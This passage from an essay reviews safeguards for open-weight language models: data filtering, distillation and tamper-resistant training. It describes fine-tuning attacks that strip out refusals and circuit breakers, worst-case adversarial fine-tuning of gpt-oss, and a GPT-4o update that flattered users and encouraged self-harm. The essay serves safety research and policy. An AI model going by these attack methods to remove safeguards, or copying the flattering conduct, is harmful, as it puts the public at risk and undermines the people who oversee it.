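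They also tried fine-tuning on harmless text, much as the Princeton and Google team had done with TAR. Training on Wikipedia articles did not bring back the biology knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, the approach behind the Representation Rerouting model in the refusal experiment. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models and not just suppressed.

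Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good training text, since even the fairly harmless WMDP materials were expensive to make. That seems plausible for biological weapons, where expertise is scarce, but they say nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such text relates to an attack's success.

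Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The team prepared 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that a person who can find the dangerous text with a search tool could also read it themselves, so the model may add little in such cases.

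Filtering does not seem to work for behaviour either. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic or to persuade to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering could help with hazardous knowledge but would not help make refusals last.

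Their models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, and even the unfiltered one scored only just over 50% on the WMDP biology questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, though this took more computation for larger models.

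Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow down how fast a model can learn a subject that was filtered out of its training text. They trained models on filtered text while repeatedly pushing them to get worse at the unwanted subject, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model.

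### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

The practical drawbacks of filtering are that the developer has to sort an enormous amount of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as the critical challenge for the method, and then train the model from scratch. A developer who has already trained a model may prefer distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first model's outputs.

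In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues had also trained a student that started from random weights. It learned to imitate the English-only model just as the bilingual model had, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen any. A student is trained to copy the first model's outputs, so it can't learn hidden knowledge that never appears in them. The approach also worked when the researchers replaced the English-only model with one that had been through ordinary unlearning. The student usually kept the wanted abilities and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted ones.

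Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 the developer keeps the unlearned model as it is. At α = 1 nothing of it is left, and the student starts from noise. Larger values of α made the knowledge harder to recover but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

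Those results come from small models made to forget Korean, or multiplication and division, and from attacks of up to 500 steps. On the WMDP questions, with Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They expect a company with its own data and more computing power to do better, though the cost would then be closer to that of training the model again.

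## What lasting safeguards would change in the debate over open release

Every method described so far reduces the model's general ability or requires extra computing power. To justify those drawbacks, a lasting safeguard has to change the decision about release. It might make an otherwise unsafe model safe to publish, or reduce the harm from one that will be published anyway.

Tamirisa and colleagues make the policy case briefly, mostly in the TAR paper's introduction. They say open weights lower costs for users and let academics study safety and security. They expect lasting safeguards to ease what they call the dual-use dilemma, and they warn that developers who release easily altered models may face lawsuits.

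### The dual-use dilemma

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both beneficial work and serious harm. Knowing why a virus culture failed would help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. Whoever controls such knowledge can help both by sharing it or neither by withholding it. "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" takes the term "dual-use dilemma" from the ethics of biology.

A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are and give a vaccine laboratory answers that it refuses to strangers. A developer who publishes weights has to make one decision for every user and for the whole model. A tamper-resistant safeguard would let the developer publish most of the model's abilities and hold back a narrow part, which laboratories could still get from a closed service. It would also give regulators a less drastic option than a ban.

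How much lasting safeguards help depends on how well a model's dangerous capabilities can be separated from its useful ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give hacking as a hard case because the skills used in attack and defence overlap so closely. An engineer fixing a flaw needs to understand how an attacker would use it, so a model that is useless to hackers may be useless to the engineer too. Safeguards ease the dilemma most where the dangerous knowledge is a specialist subject that few users need, which is truer of virology than of computer security.

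### Reasonable care

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Tamirisa and colleagues write that it requires AI developers to exercise reasonable care, meaning reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. They argue that if malicious users can easily customize a model to cause critical harm, its developer may have unintentionally fallen short of that standard. They cite no case or statute for this, so it is best read as a prediction about what courts might decide.

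Foreseeability looks easier to establish, because researchers have shown many times that a little fine-tuning removes refusals. It would be harder to show that the developer passed up a reasonable precaution, and that this caused the harm, when a stranger deliberately retrained the model and used it to commit a crime. The developer's lawyers could point out that TAR lowers general ability considerably and still fails against some attacks. The other side could answer that the reasonable precaution was to keep the weights private.

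As tamper-resistance gets better and cheaper, developers who leave it out will look more careless, including university groups with small budgets. That is awkward for people who want more open models. But fear of lawsuits might also push private companies to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues say they currently have limited incentives to do.

### Releases that nobody can undo

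In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier one. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Developers can't recall weights once they are published, which is a good reason to learn as much as possible beforehand. One way is to release in stages, where the developer gives a small group access first, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later.

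A developer can also keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and the constant traffic between the user's machine and the server slows the model down. Alternatively, a developer can publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs it has encrypted. Existing systems for this are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than the eight billion in the TAR experiments. Casper and colleagues discuss both methods as intermediate steps, since neither gives users a full model they can run independently. Waiting is therefore the practical option for most developers.

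### What an open model adds

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This misuse is undisputed, but people disagree about the risk of larger harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, for which there is much less evidence.

People who take the marginal-risk view judge a release by what it adds to search engines, textbooks and existing models. A model that explains something dangerous adds little if a library book explains it just as well. They can fairly object that much of the research on safeguards, including the TAR experiments, does not make this comparison.

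The baseline for judging a new open model's risk rises with each more capable release. If each model is 3% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it, every release looks harmless by comparison, but after 24 of them the best model is about twice as useful as at the start. A lasting safeguard could stop this rise in one subject, but only if nearly every leading developer used it, because a single unprotected model of the same ability would raise the baseline for everyone.

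Open models are also not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

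By Raschka's count, several flagship open models since 2024 have come out roughly two to six months behind closed ones, while both groups have become much more capable. A model's absolute ability matters more to an attacker than its rank. The lag matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have to prepare after an ability appears in a model that a company supervises and before it appears in one that nobody supervises.

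Cybersecurity has provided something like a real test of the marginal-risk view. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, some commentators expected a disaster if criminals got hold of it. That autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people began calling "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He also doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how companies work with software.

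Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but open models can now do some of the later steps. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working browser exploits before users had received the update. The added risk in cybersecurity is therefore real, though so far it seems to have burdened defenders heavily rather than overwhelmed them. Nobody would want to release a model to find out whether the same is true in biology.

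### Deciding as if the safeguards had failed

OpenAI took a different approach before releasing gpt-oss and attacked its own model, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous these versions were. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than the one in most of the TAR tests, which used 500-step attacks.

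They made two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological threats. The second comparison, which bears directly on marginal risk, was with three open-weight models already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

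The altered gpt-oss almost never refused requests and lost little ability, but it did worse than o3 overall in both fields. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

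The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team had not retrained those models for harm. As they acknowledge, this understates how dangerous the others could become. If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss look worse, so it erred on the side of caution. A more serious limitation is that attackers will keep inventing better training methods and applying them to the same published weights. OpenAI also judged its own model by a threshold it had written.

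Still, this is a sensible way to decide, because it does not rely on any safeguard surviving fine-tuning. It works well while the altered model stays below the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the developer has to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that lasts, and a method like TAR would matter most in that case.

Open models may already have reached that point. By the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI was treating another closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. That was more than a year ago, and open models have generally been only months behind closed ones. If biology follows the general pattern, the best open models have passed ChatGPT Agent, though the general and cybersecurity indexes do not measure biological capability directly.

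### The objection from openness

In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. He writes that these people did not ask anyone's permission and could not have rented the models they now own.

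Anyone who values open models for the freedom to modify them might well object to tamper-resistance. The owner of a TAR model cannot freely decide what to teach it, because the developer has made that decision in advance. The standard definition of open source forbids licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour. That rule does not cover training methods, but a safeguard that blocks virology has much the same effect as such a licence. TAR could also be used to block subjects other than weapons, because the developer chooses what goes in the forget set. A developer under political pressure could include a period of history.

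One reply is that every developer already decides what a model learns by choosing its training text. This is a better defence of data filtering than of TAR. The owner of a filtered model can still teach it the missing subject, given enough text and computing power, while TAR is designed to make that teaching fail. Someone who cares about openness could consistently accept filtering and reject TAR.

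The stronger reply is political. Krikorian writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. After a serious attack with an open model, it might well choose a ban, and a narrow restriction on virology would then have been worth accepting to keep everything else open. Casper and colleagues similarly say that tools for managing the risks can help preserve the benefits by avoiding a backlash. But a restriction that anyone can remove in an afternoon will not prevent the attack or the backlash.

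### False security, and models that should stay closed

An overstated safeguard could be worse than none, because a regulator who reads that a model is tamper-resistant may allow a release that would otherwise have been stopped. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues estimate that the best withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The TAR team narrowed its claims after outside researchers tested them.

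The best protection against exaggerated claims is to decide on release as OpenAI did, by assuming that the safeguards will fail and treating any resistance they provide as a bonus. An exaggerated claim then cannot lead to a bad release. But this rule takes away much of what the researchers behind TAR hoped for, because a safeguard that is ignored in the decision cannot make an unsafe model safe to publish. It can only reduce the harm from models that would be published anyway. It could do more only if developers trusted it enough to rely on it, and no current method has reached that point.

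Some people conclude that the most dangerous models should not have open weights. Casper and 21 co-authors, including Dan Hendrycks of the TAR team, accept that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. They add that keeping other models closed might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power.

I would put more weight on timing than either side usually does. If one developer keeps a model closed and others publish a similar one three to six months later, the first developer has delayed access by only those months. That delay is valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, but less so in biology, where preparing vaccines and treatments can take years. Keeping weights private does much more good if the other leading developers do it too.

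### What developers report and governments ask

Casper and colleagues list five kinds of technical measure for open-weight models: tamper-resistant training, choosing training data, testing models after tampering, releasing in stages, and tracing where a model came from and how people have changed it. Tracing will not stop an attack, but it can help researchers identify which models people are misusing. Treating tamper-resistant training as one measure among several fits the TAR paper's description of tamper-resistance as a supplement to other efforts.

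Casper's team checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after tampering. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a developer can adopt a measure that has little effect. The company had cut several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a comparable one trained without the cut. O'Brien's team took a much stronger step by removing nearly all such material.

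A June 2026 executive order provided for US government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. In August, the White House told leading companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the tests were voluntary and covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open models might be reviewed later if their abilities increased sharply.

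Nine days after that meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described reported plans to include powerful open-weight models after all. The White House finalized the framework that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what developers were being asked to do.

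Developers of open models need to test before release more than developers of closed models do, although there is a case for testing closed models first, since new abilities usually appear there. Testing another company's closed model cannot show whether an open model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. An American requirement would also bind Amazon more easily than the Chinese developer of Kimi, whose model is more capable than Amazon's and just as easy to download.
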